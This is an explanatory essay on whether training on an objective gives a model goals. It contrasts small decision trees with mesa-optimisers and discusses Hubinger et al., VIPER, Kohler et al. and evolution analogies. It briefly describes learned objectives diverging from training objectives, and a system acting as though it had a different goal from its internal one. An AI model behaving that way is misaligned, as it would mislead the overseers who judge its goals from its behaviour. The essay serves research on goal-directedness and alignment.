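# Decision trees and other simple trained models: does training on an objective give a system goals?

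## What training on an objective does, and what having a goal could mean

In machine learning, programmers choose a general form for a program, with many adjustable parts, and let a procedure called training set those parts instead of writing the program's rules themselves. The objective is a score, computed by formula, that training uses to choose between versions of the program. The version that training ends with is the trained model. Practitioners call the score a loss when it counts errors and training pushes it down. They call it a reward when it is given for what the model does in some environment, such as points in a game, and they call training on rewards reinforcement learning.

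Training pushes a score in one direction for a long time, so people tend to describe the resulting system as wanting something. They say that a chess program wants to win, a recommendation system wants clicks, and a chatbot that learned from human ratings wants approval. They infer that a system wants X because its developers trained it to maximise X. It matters whether this inference is sound, because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what a system would pursue in situations that its training never covered.

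Inferring that a system trained on X has X as its goal involves two claims, that the system has a goal and that the goal is X. A model might have no goal at all, or it might have a different goal that merely coincided with X during training. An experiment showing that a game-playing program ignores its score therefore leaves open whether the program has some other goal. If the program does head single-mindedly for something, the experimenter still has to show that this thing is its reward.

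### What training leaves behind

A decision tree is a model that runs each input through a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions and returns the answer stored at the end of the branch. It is a good place to start because anyone can read the whole model.

Suppose a bank has records of ten past loans. Five borrowers repaid and five defaulted, and for each the bank knows the income and whether the borrower owned a car. It wants a tree that predicts what a new borrower will do. The manual page scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, which documents a widely used software library, sets out the usual procedure. The software begins with all ten loans in one group and measures how mixed the group is. A common measure is the Gini impurity,

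$$H = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group that belongs to class $k$. If every loan in the group ended the same way, the impurity is zero. With two classes it is highest at an even mix, which is what the bank has: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Next the software tests candidate questions, each formed by combining a column of the records with a possible cut-off. For each candidate, it divides the loans into two groups, computes the impurity of each, and averages the two, weighted by group size. Suppose "is the income above 30,000?" puts four repaid loans and one default on one side, and one repaid loan and four defaults on the other. Each group then has an impurity of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the average is also 0.32, and the question has lowered the impurity by 0.18. If "does the borrower own a car?" splits the loans three to two and two to three, the average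 is 0.48, a reduction of only 0.02, so the software chooses the income question. It could split each group again in the same way, until it reaches a limit on depth or group size, but one question is enough for this example.

The finished tree predicts default if the income is 30,000 or less and repayment otherwise. It gets eight of the ten loans right.

The rule contains a column, a cut-off and two answers. Training used the impurity formula to choose the question, but the rule doesn't contain the formula, or anything about banks or about defaults being bad. According to scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure*, the software does store an impurity value for each node of the tree, along with the number of training examples that reached it. But it needs only the column, the cut-off and the stored answer to classify a new applicant, so one could overwrite every impurity value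 with zero without changing any predictions.

There was a search in all this, of course. Something generated candidate questions, scored them and kept the best. But the training software did that, and it had finished before the first new applicant walked in. (It was a fairly short-sighted search, too. scikit-learn notes that finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods take the best split at each node and never revisit it.)

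The difference shows when conditions change. Suppose inflation doubles everyone's income. Nearly every applicant now earns more than 30,000, so the tree predicts repayment for nearly all of them, including future defaulters. A loan officer who wanted to avoid defaults would see the losses and raise the cut-off, but the tree keeps using 30,000. Researchers call this kind of change, where the situations after training differ from those in training, a distribution shift.

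A loan classifier only labels things, so nobody credits it with desires, but a decision tree can also choose actions. A policy is the rule by which a model turns what it observes into an action, and a tree can serve as one if it stores "go left" where the loan tree has "default". A tree trained on rewards can cross a small grid world this way. The loan example proves that a model can earn a good score without containing the objective, but its small size is a more serious limit. A neural network may have billions of adjustable numbers, enough for far more than one comparison, and an example with ten loans can't show what the network uses them for.

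### Optimised for an outcome, or optimising for it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes any system's "purpose", meaning what someone or something optimised it to do, from its "goal", meaning what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Every trained model has a purpose in this sense, but it has a goal only if it is itself an optimiser. In the paper, an optimiser is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on which algorithm it runs, however good its results are. By this test, the software that grew the loan tree is an optimiser, but the tree itself is not.

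In a companion essay, *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, summarised the point as "optimised ≠ optimising". He supports it with two cases, bottle caps and human beings, which bear on different halves of the inference from being trained on an objective to having a goal.

The bottle cap example comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* by Filan, who gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan uses it against a tempting family of definitions, on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acting randomly. A lid screwed onto a bottle of water easily meets such a definition, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. Yet the lid is a rigid object that takes no action to keep the water in. Its shape was chosen by a designer who wanted the water to stay in the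 bottle.

Filan did not think the lid example settled the matter, because a rival definition excludes the lid. It counts a thing as an optimiser only if that is the simplest way to describe it, and "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a lid. So he added the example of his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, so his bank balance is far higher than it would be if his liver failed, and the liver could do hardly anything to raise it further. The tempting definition therefore leads to the absurd conclusion that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

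The definition also fails the other way round, as Filan later realised in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Frankfurt-style counterexamples are thought experiments about moral responsibility in which a person chooses to do something, unaware that a standby arrangement would have forced the same result. A machine can be in a similar position. For example, a controller might plan how to keep a greenhouse warm while a backup heater is ready to hold the same temperature if the controller breaks. Removing the controller would not change the temperature, even though the controller is planning how to maintain it.

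Filan concluded that a good definition has to refer to the algorithm inside, partly because one would like to know whether software is optimising before running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition. Some readers doubted that one has to look inside. One commenter on the post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including when people are trying hard to get it off, and anyone could see that difference from outside. This seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests a second way to define a goal.

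Some trained models may themselves run an internal search, guided by an objective represented within them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they take to mean "below", as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole trained model, not to a separate agent inside it. They call the training procedure the base optimiser, the score it uses the base objective, and the objective of the model's own search the mesa-objective. Programmers write down only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training, so the two can differ. Which tasks or kinds of training make a mesa-optimiser likely is a further, mostly theoretical question.

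Human evolution is the standard illustration of such a difference. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms by inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives leave behind. According to Hubinger and colleagues, plants carry out heuristics that selection produced and pursue no goals of their own. Selection also produced humans, whose brains do search for ways to reach goals. But few people care about the frequency of their alleles, though they do care about related things such as family and legacy. Many decide to have no children, and Mikulik remarks that donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular if people cared about replication directly.

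The idea is older than its use in AI. In a 1992 chapter quoted in the reference entry *Adaptation Executors*, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", because selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to the situation at hand. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses food as an example. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily but now leads people to Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to diverge from what their makers wanted in much the same way.

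That last step has drawn much criticism. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers the analogy instead of a theory that data could refute. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. (Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It changes the adjustable numbers in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score.) *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution is not a person and has no goals. It adds that researchers can now directly study how trained AIs behave on unfamiliar inputs, which is better than reasoning from biology.

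The critics have a case against using evolution to forecast what AI systems will want. But one counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that a system trained to maximise X wants X. Humans are a counterexample, because they pursue things other than what evolution selected for. It does not matter here that evolution has no goals, since the Gini formula has none either. The analogy does not show how often gradient descent yields something like a plant, something like a person, or something unlike both, and Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

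### Two senses of "goal"

So far "goal" has mostly been used in an internal sense, in which a system has a goal if it represents an outcome internally and its computation uses that representation to choose actions. Every mesa-optimiser has a goal in this sense, but the sense is a little wider than that. A robot that stores the position of a charging station and always drives straight towards it uses a represented outcome to choose its movements, although it never compares two plans. It is also not settled how much the search itself matters. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but admit that they do not know whether it is necessary or sufficient.

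In the behavioural sense, a system has a goal if we can predict what it does, including in new situations, by assuming that it pursues a particular outcome. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a formal version from MacDermott and colleagues, which makes this a matter of degree. A decision is goal-directed towards some measure of success to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming the system is optimising that measure. The standard example is a mouse in a maze. Assuming that the mouse is after the cheese lets us predict its turns if it keeps moving towards the cheese wherever we put it, but not if it wanders at random.

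The words "including in new situations" matter most, because without them everything has a goal. One can always invent an objective that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else, so a bottle cap scores perfectly at the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues mention this construction to set it aside as uninformative. New situations also make it possible to distinguish between rival goals. Both they and Mikulik describe an agent that earns reward for reaching the exit door of a maze, where every door in training is red. In the test mazes, the doors are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. The agent may go to the blue door, flail and walk into walls, or competently reach a red object every time. Its training score would have been the same in all three cases.

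Whether a model has a goal can depend on whether we use the internal or the behavioural sense. Suppose a warehouse robot runs on a lookup table that stores a separate move for every square of the floor, each the next step on the shortest path to the charging station. If someone pushes the robot off course, it finds its way back. "It is heading for the charger" predicts its movements perfectly, so it has a goal in the behavioural sense. It has none in the internal sense, because it only uses the entry for the square it stands on. But if someone moves the charging station to another wall, the robot still drives to the old spot. The judgement that it had a goal in the behavioural sense therefore depended on which new situations the observer thought to try.

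A planner with a bad map gives the opposite result. It represents the charger internally, compares routes and picks the one it predicts will get there. But its map is a mirror image of the building, so it keeps running into shelves, and an observer would see no sign that it is trying to reach the charger. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this as a general difficulty for behavioural tests, since a system may fail consistently because it lacks ability, and an observer may wrongly conclude that it lacks a goal. They also raise the more worrying possibility that a system with one internal goal could behave as though it had another because doing so is useful to it. Such a system would have a goal in both senses, but a different goal in each.

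Researchers disagree about which sense should take precedence. Mikulik prefers the internal one because he thinks an account of how a system makes its decisions explains more than generalisations about its behaviour, though he concedes that nobody has a good way to make the idea of an internal goal precise. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either approach measures an objective property, partly because a goal can be specified at different levels of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might want the cheese only if it can eat it now, or even if it has to wait until tomorrow. These are different goals, and most experiments cannot distinguish them. Looking inside the mouse does not obviously help, since someone still has to decide which internal state counts as wanting which thing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness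 indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

That conclusion may be too strong for very simple systems. One can read the whole loan tree and find no representation of an outcome, whatever level of detail one uses to describe it. The problem is real for larger models, and as of 2026 Arghal and colleagues still find no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

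## Decision trees trained on rewards

The loan tree only sorts applicants, and its answers don't affect who applies next. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions change the situations it meets later, and a reward may arrive many steps after the action that made it possible. Even so, a policy for a grid of four cells earns the highest possible reward without looking ahead or storing what it is heading for.

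### A policy with one question

In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) use a grid two cells wide and two cells high. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of such a task, and consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. The agent's position is a pair of coordinates, where x is 0.5 in the left column and 1.5 in the right, and y is 0.5 in the bottom row and 1.5 in the top. On each turn the agent goes up, down, left or right. Any action in the bottom right cell earns a reward of 1, and no other action earns a reward. An agent that reaches the bottom right cell stays there permanently.

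The objective is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for a little less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ is the cell at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which Kohler and colleagues set to 0.99. An agent that starts in the bottom right cell collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Each move an agent needs to reach that cell multiplies this total by 0.99.

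One optimal policy is a decision tree with a single test. It goes right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. It does the following from the four possible starting cells.

| Start | x, y | Moves to the rewarded cell | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right | 1.5, 0.5 | none | 100 |
| Bottom left | 0.5, 0.5 | right | 99 |
| Top right | 1.5, 1.5 | down | 99 |
| Top left | 0.5, 1.5 | right, down | 98.01 |

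No policy can get there in fewer moves, so a neural network of any size could at best equal this tree. (A twin that goes right if y ≤ 1 and down otherwise is just as good.)

The tree consists of two stored actions and one test, which compares the column, x, with a cut-off of 1. It doesn't contain the reward, the discount, or the location of the rewarded cell. It has no representation of where a move leads, and it doesn't compare actions, because each answer to the test leads to exactly one. Since the tree doesn't use y, it runs the same computation in the rewarded cell as in the cell above it and returns "down" in both, so nothing in that computation indicates that the agent has arrived.

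An observer could predict every move by assuming that the agent was heading for the bottom right corner. The tree therefore arguably has a goal in the behavioural sense, at least as long as nobody changes the grid, but it has no goal in the internal sense.

### What one case refutes

One exception is enough to refute the claim that every system trained on an objective has a goal in the internal sense, but the exception has to be a trained system. Kohler and colleagues calculated by hand that the one-question tree is optimal, which doesn't show that training can produce it. But they also ran training procedures that could have returned other trees, and some of the runs ended with this one, so it is such an exception.

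The grid-world tree is a counterexample to the general claim that training on an objective gives a system goals, but it gives no information about how often training produces them. The programmers allowed only trees with no memory, which left the model no room to represent an outcome and compute with it, and they chose a task in which the reward never moves. The tree still refutes the general claim, which covers small models and easy tasks too. Someone who holds only that reinforcement learning usually produces goals in networks with room for them can accept the example without changing their view.

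How much further the case extends depends partly on whether small trees can do tasks harder than crossing a grid, and on whether training produces trees that can.

### Trees that copy a neural network

The procedure that grew the loan tree needs examples labeled with the right answer. A game gives only a score, perhaps at the end, without showing which of several hundred moves earned it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoided this problem by first training a neural network on the rewards and then using the network to label examples for a tree. Their method, VIPER, is still a standard point of comparison.

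VIPER starts by letting the network play and recording each situation along with the action the network chose. It fits a tree to these records in the usual way and lets the tree play. The tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network never got into, so VIPER also records which action the network would choose in those. It then fits a new tree to all the records and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

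That much comes from an older algorithm called DAGGER. Bastani and colleagues added a weighting, because a wrong move in some situations costs nothing and in others loses the game. For each situation $s$ they computed

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward to expect if the network carries on from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total to expect if the first action is $a$ and the network then takes over. The difference is the cost of the worst available move. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to it, so the tree spends its questions where they matter. On the Atari game Pong, a perfect tree from DAGGER had 7,967 nodes and one from VIPER had 769. (A node is a question or a stored answer.)

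| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it upright, and in this version the cart also has to travel to the right. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot. For Atari Pong, the tree received seven numbers that software had extracted from the screen images, such as the position and speed of the ball.

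In cart-pole, a tree with one question and two stored actions earns a perfect score, although the task seems to need anticipation. The state consists of four continuous quantities: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast the pole is turning. Kohler and colleagues later trained trees by imitation on the ordinary version of the task. A typical tree pushed the cart left if the pole's angular velocity was at or below 0.01 and right otherwise, and it averaged about 185 out of 200. Pushing the cart the way the pole is falling keeps the pole up, and the tree doesn't need to represent the fall or anything that comes after it.

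Small trees can also be checked for failures that a score misses. Bastani and colleagues translated the 31-node Pong tree and the rules of the simplified game into logical formulas and used a solver to search for any way the tree could lose. Although the tree had a perfect score, the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed this, and so did making the paddle one unit longer. On another version of cart-pole, they found that neither the tree nor the network was stable, meaning guaranteed to bring the pole to rest upright. The reward required only that the pole not drop below a certain height. Someone who assumed that these controllers wanted the pole upright would have wrongly expected them to be stable.

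Decision trees become harder to read as they grow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, but that a person can't work through a deep tree unaided. A tree of 9,757 nodes is much too large for anyone to take in as a whole.

VIPER's trees also have a weakness as evidence about rewards, because only the network learned from the reward. The tree was trained to agree with the network, with disagreements weighted by how much reward they would lose. Someone could argue that the network had a goal and that the copying removed it. The trees still show that a system can score highly on these tasks without having a goal in the internal sense. Finding out how reward affects a tree requires training the tree on the reward itself.

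### Trees trained on the reward itself

One way to do this is to fix the shape of the tree in advance. The programmers decide how deep it is and how its nodes connect, and training fills in the questions and the actions. Because the set of adjustable parts is fixed, gradient methods can improve them in small steps, much as they do with a neural network. Kohler and colleagues report that such methods can perform well. But a tree that is too small may be unable to represent a good policy, and one that is too big needs pruning afterwards. They also cite Marton and colleagues (2025), who found in *Mitigating information loss in tree-based reinforcement learning via direct optimization* that such training often needs extra stabilising techniques, such as adjusting the number of examples per update during training, to match imitation.

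In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin and colleagues (2021) let training determine the tree's shape as well. They did this by letting the policy, on each turn, either make an ordinary move or test a condition such as x ≤ 1. The policy receives only the range in which each of the agent's coordinates must lie, given the results of its tests since the last move.

Suppose the agent starts in the top left cell of the four-cell grid. The policy's input is "x between 0 and 2, y between 0 and 2", which is true of every cell. The policy uses a turn to test whether x ≤ 1. The answer is yes, so the input becomes "x between 0 and 1, y between 0 and 2", and the agent moves right. The move resets the input to the original bounds, so the policy repeats the test. This time the answer is no, and the agent moves down into the rewarded cell.

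To read a tree off such a policy, one starts with the input for "anywhere" and looks up what the policy does. If it asks a question, the question becomes a node with two branches, and one looks up what the policy does after each answer. If it moves, that move goes at the end of the branch. The coordinates have to stay hidden, since a policy that received them would not need to ask any questions and there would be no tree to read. Each question also earns a fixed reward, ζ (zeta), which the programmers choose. A low ζ favours short trees, and a high one favours trees with many questions. If ζ is above 1, the best policy in the four-cell grid is to ask questions forever and never move.

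### Why training misses the one-question tree

Kohler and colleagues tested this approach on the four cells, where they already knew the right answer. When ζ is between 0 and 1, the best tree has a single question. At ζ = 0.5 its average score is about 73.9, which is lower than the scores in the table above because every other turn is now used for a question. A tree with no questions, which always goes right, scores 49.75 because it never leaves the top row. Training should therefore produce the one-question tree, but it usually doesn't.

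The trouble comes from hiding the coordinates. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of how much reward will follow each action on each input. Before any question is asked, the input is the same in all four cells, so Q-learning keeps a single estimate for "go right" across all of them, though going right is excellent in the bottom left cell and useless in the top right one. This estimate is an average weighted by how much time the agent spends in each cell, which depends on its policy. When training changes the policy, the weights shift and previously accurate estimates become wrong. Correcting one estimate can make others less accurate.

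In an ordinary task of this kind, where the policy receives the full state, some policy is best from every state, so improving the policy in one state never conflicts with improving it in another. That mathematical guarantee is also missing here, and the best policy depends on the starting cell. From the top right cell, the best policy is to go down every time, which is worth 99. The one-question tree is worth only about 73.9 from there, although it is the best tree on average over all four cells.

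Random policies create another problem. A policy that flips a coin between "right" and "down" eventually reaches the rewarded cell from anywhere without using any turns on questions, and for a range of ζ it outscores every tree. Methods that allow random choices therefore tend towards policies that aren't ordinary decision trees. Kohler and colleagues also cite a 1994 result by Michael Littman that finding the best fixed policy under hidden information is NP-hard in general, even when all the rules of the task are known. In practice, no known method stays fast as such problems grow.

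The benchmark ran each algorithm 10,000 times, with 100 runs at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1. The most common result was a tree with no questions. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning returned such a tree in almost every run. Variants with access to the true coordinates only during training found the one-question tree more often, but none found it reliably.

Kohler and colleagues then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings for each algorithm, with a million training steps per run. Q-learning ended with the one-question tree 3% of the time. When the policy could use the coordinates, the same algorithm found an optimal policy 50% of the time.

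That comparison suggests that the hidden coordinates are the cause, and another experiment supports this. It applied the same kind of training to a classification task, in which the policy labels one of four points and the next point is drawn at random. The policy still has to make queries to identify the point, but its labels no longer affect which points come up, so the averages behind the estimates don't change. Training consistently found the best tree on this task.

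The same difficulty appears in larger tasks. Topin and colleagues had reported that direct training and imitation gave trees of similar quality on cart-pole, but Kohler and colleagues could not reproduce this. The original paper left out some details, including its method for limiting tree depth, so Kohler's team ran several versions 20 times each. With the best settings they found, direct training averaged 53 out of 200 with one standard algorithm and 139 with another. A few runs gave good trees, the best scoring about 175, but the most common trees used trivial strategies that scored around 10, such as always pushing the cart in the same direction. Imitation consistently gave good trees, and the best scored 200.

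Imitation can also miss a simple solution. Every action is equally good in the rewarded cell of the grid, so the policy being imitated may take any action there. If it goes left, it uses three actions across the grid (right, down and left), but a tree with one question can choose between only two. The imitating tree may then be "if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go left", which moves back and forth along the top row and never collects the reward. VIPER found an optimal one-question tree nearly every time when Kohler and colleagues broke ties between equally good actions at random, but it often failed when they always took the first action on the list.

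The existence of a simple rule is therefore not enough to predict that training will find it. The one-question tree is about as simple as a useful policy can be, and it scores better than any other tree, yet most direct runs missed it. Bastani and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, had observed that neural networks often outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, even where a simpler model could represent an equally good solution. The missed runs are not evidence that training favours goals, because most of them ended with something even simpler than the one-question tree. Explaining which solutions training favours when a model has room for both fixed rules and internal search requires a separate theory.

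### Small trees found by search, and large ones that write stories

One can avoid the difficulties of learning by trying every tree. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, in *In Search of Trees*, a conference paper from 2025, do this for control tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. They choose a limit on the size of the tree and a finite list of possible questions, run candidate trees in a simulator, and keep the one that reaches the target in the fewest steps. For a tree of fixed shape with $n$ questions, the number of candidates grows as

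$$|P|^n \cdot |A|^{n+1},$$

where $|P|$ is the number of possible questions and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 40 possible questions, two actions and a tree that asks three questions, that already makes about a million trees.

The method is practical because it can skip testing most of the trees. Suppose the simulator has just run a tree with the question "is the angle at least 1?", and the angle never fell between 1 and 2 during the run. Changing the cut-off to 2 would not have changed any decision, so the method doesn't need to test that tree. Demirović and colleagues report that this can cut the running time by orders of magnitude, and that they found optimal small trees for classical control benchmarks in reasonable time. "Optimal" here means best among trees of that size built from the available questions, for the chosen starting positions and a simulator with no randomness. They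 note that not every task has a small tree that solves it.

As with the loan tree, only the program that selected the tree contains the target. The selected tree consists of a few cut-offs with actions attached.

At the other extreme, some trees produce language. In *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling*, Gan, Galanti and colleagues (2024) trained an ensemble, many trees whose outputs are added together, to continue short stories written for small children. The training target was the next word rather than a reward. Their system turns each word of the story so far into a list of 100 numbers and averages these lists, giving recent words more weight. The trees use this average to predict the list for the next word. The system picks the word with the closest list, adds it to the story and repeats the process.

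With about 300,000 nodes in total, the trees outscored a small neural language model with about a million parameters. But the test was easy. Each system continued 100 story openings by 20 words, and GPT-4 graded the results on grammar, creativity, consistency and plot. The trees' grades were comparable to those of GPT-4 itself, probably because 20 words are too few to distinguish the systems well. The number lists also came from a separate neural method, so the trees didn't learn the meanings of words by themselves. Still, choosing the words for text this fluent evidently doesn't require a neural network.

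The theoretical half of the paper bears more directly on goals. Gan and colleagues first prove that an ordinary tree, which answers in a single pass, needs at least $2^n$ endpoints to tell whether a string of $n$ zeros and ones has an even number of ones. Flipping any one digit changes the answer, so every branch has to check every digit. For 30 digits, that means more than a billion endpoints. But a small tree can solve the problem if it can write down intermediate results and read them back. It goes through the digits one at a time and writes "even" or "odd" after each. The tree can be small because each step depends only on the last word written and the next digit.

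They also prove that a tree used in this way can imitate any computer program that runs within a fixed amount of memory and time. That includes a program that lists possible plans, scores them and picks the best. So in principle a tree that reads its own output could search for good plans, completing one small step of the search on each pass. The grid-world tree can't, because it makes one pass per move and keeps nothing from one move to the next. To establish that a system whose decision rule is a tree lacks a goal in the internal sense, one also has to check what the system stores and feeds back into the tree.

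### Is a decision tree only a format?

A more sweeping objection is that "decision tree" describes only how a system is written down. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to write neural networks as trees that give exactly the same outputs. If trees have no goals, it would seem to follow that neural networks have none either. That conclusion needs much more support, so perhaps the argument about the grid world does too.

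The rewriting is easiest to follow for a ReLU network, a common type. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, often with a constant. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore performs a yes-or-no test of whether its sum is positive.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, and two units that compute x − y and x + y − 2. Its output is the sum of whichever of these values are positive. The equivalent tree first tests whether x − y is positive and then whether x + y − 2 is. If both are, the output is (x − y) + (x + y − 2) = 2x − 2. If only the first is, the output is x − y. If only the second is, it is x + y − 2, and if neither is, it is 0. This tree has four endpoints and gives the same output as the network for every input. Further layers work the same way, because once the test results for one layer are known,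 the sums in the next layer are again simple formulas in x and y. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network that passes information in only one direction has an exactly equivalent tree.

In 2023, *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* applied the rewriting to policy networks that learned from rewards, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* applied it to neural network controllers. The questions in these trees are more complicated than those in the grid world because each tests a weighted sum of many inputs instead of a single coordinate.

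Size is a bigger difference, because every extra unit can double the number of endpoints. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that a network with $M$ units can represent a tree with $2^M$ endpoints. Ten units give 1,024. Three hundred units, which is tiny by current standards, could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could read or even store the tree. For many networks the real number is lower, because some combinations of answers contradict each other.

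Any decision tree can also be rewritten as a three-layer network, as *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves. The grid-world policy needs only one ReLU unit, which computes max(0, x − 1). Its output is zero in the left column and 0.5 in the right, so the rule becomes "go right if the output is zero, otherwise go down". Translating a policy between the two forms does not change whether it has a goal.

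So the objection is right that calling a system a tree doesn't show whether it has a goal. The grid-world argument depends on the policy being small enough to read in full, so that we can see that no part of it represents an outcome. The argument would work equally well for a one-unit network or three lines of code. The equivalence between networks and trees can't extend the argument to large networks, because the equivalence covers only outputs, and a goal in the internal sense depends on how a system arrives at its outputs. For example, a planner for the four-cell grid could store a map, work out where each route leads and pick the shortest route to the reward. With ties broken the right way, it would go right from the left column and down from the right column, exactly as the one-question tree does. Replacing the planner with the tree would never change the agent's moves, but that would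 not mean the planner had no goal.

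## Theory of when training favours fixed rules and when it favours internal search

Whether training produces a fixed rule or an internal search presumably depends on the task, the form of the model and the training procedure. Hubinger and colleagues offered hypotheses about these conditions in the second part of their 2019 paper. They expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they noted that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser without a precise definition of the term.

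*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives noughts and crosses as an example of a task that needs only simple rules. Fewer than 6,000 positions can arise, and a player who follows a short list of rules (complete a line if you can, otherwise block your opponent's, and so on) never loses. A model that looked ahead would score no better. The paper also notes that a lookup table can never be a mesa-optimiser, whatever the task.

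Chess and Go have far too many positions for a program to store the best move for each. The best programs at the time of Hubinger and colleagues' paper combined a trained network with a tree search, written by programmers, that explored possible continuations before each move. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network trained to play chess well without a programmed search would have to learn something like tree search. They added "assuming reasonable computational constraints" in a footnote, because a big enough table could hold the best move for every chess position.

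### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

They explain the contrast with a toy model that measures optimisation in bits. One bit halves a set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation. Producing a trained model that does $x$ bits of search whenever it acts costs $f(x)$ bits of training. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning fixed responses, and training has to spread them over all $N$ situations. The search needs no spreading, because the trained model applies all of it to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

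$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits of optimisation, and the toy model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify $f$. For illustration, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$, so that each extra bit of search takes more optimization power than the last.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Total with search | Total without search |
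|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are only two kinds of situation (N = 2). At N = 200, the whole training budget goes into search. As N increases further, the total stays at 100 bits, while the total from tuning alone keeps falling.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that each kind of situation needs a separate policy. Suppose the 200 situations fall into four groups, and one response works for every situation in a group. Training then has to tune only four responses, so N = 4, and search raises the total from 2,500 bits to 2,501. The grid world in the previous section works like this, since its four cells need only two responses.

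The result also depends on the shape of $f$. With $f(x) = x^2$, a little search takes very few bits, but an incomplete search algorithm may be useless. If any working search needs 5,000 bits on top of $x^2$, the best total with search at N = 100 is 75 bits, which is worse than the 100 bits from tuning alone. Search then gives a higher total only when N is above about 141.

Hubinger and colleagues also assume that $f$ doesn't depend on $N$, since a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. This seems more plausible for the algorithm than for the knowledge it needs. To work well, search needs information about which actions are available, what they lead to and how good the results are. Chess programs with built-in search also have the rules of the game built in, but a model that has to learn how its environment works may have more to learn as the environment becomes more varied.

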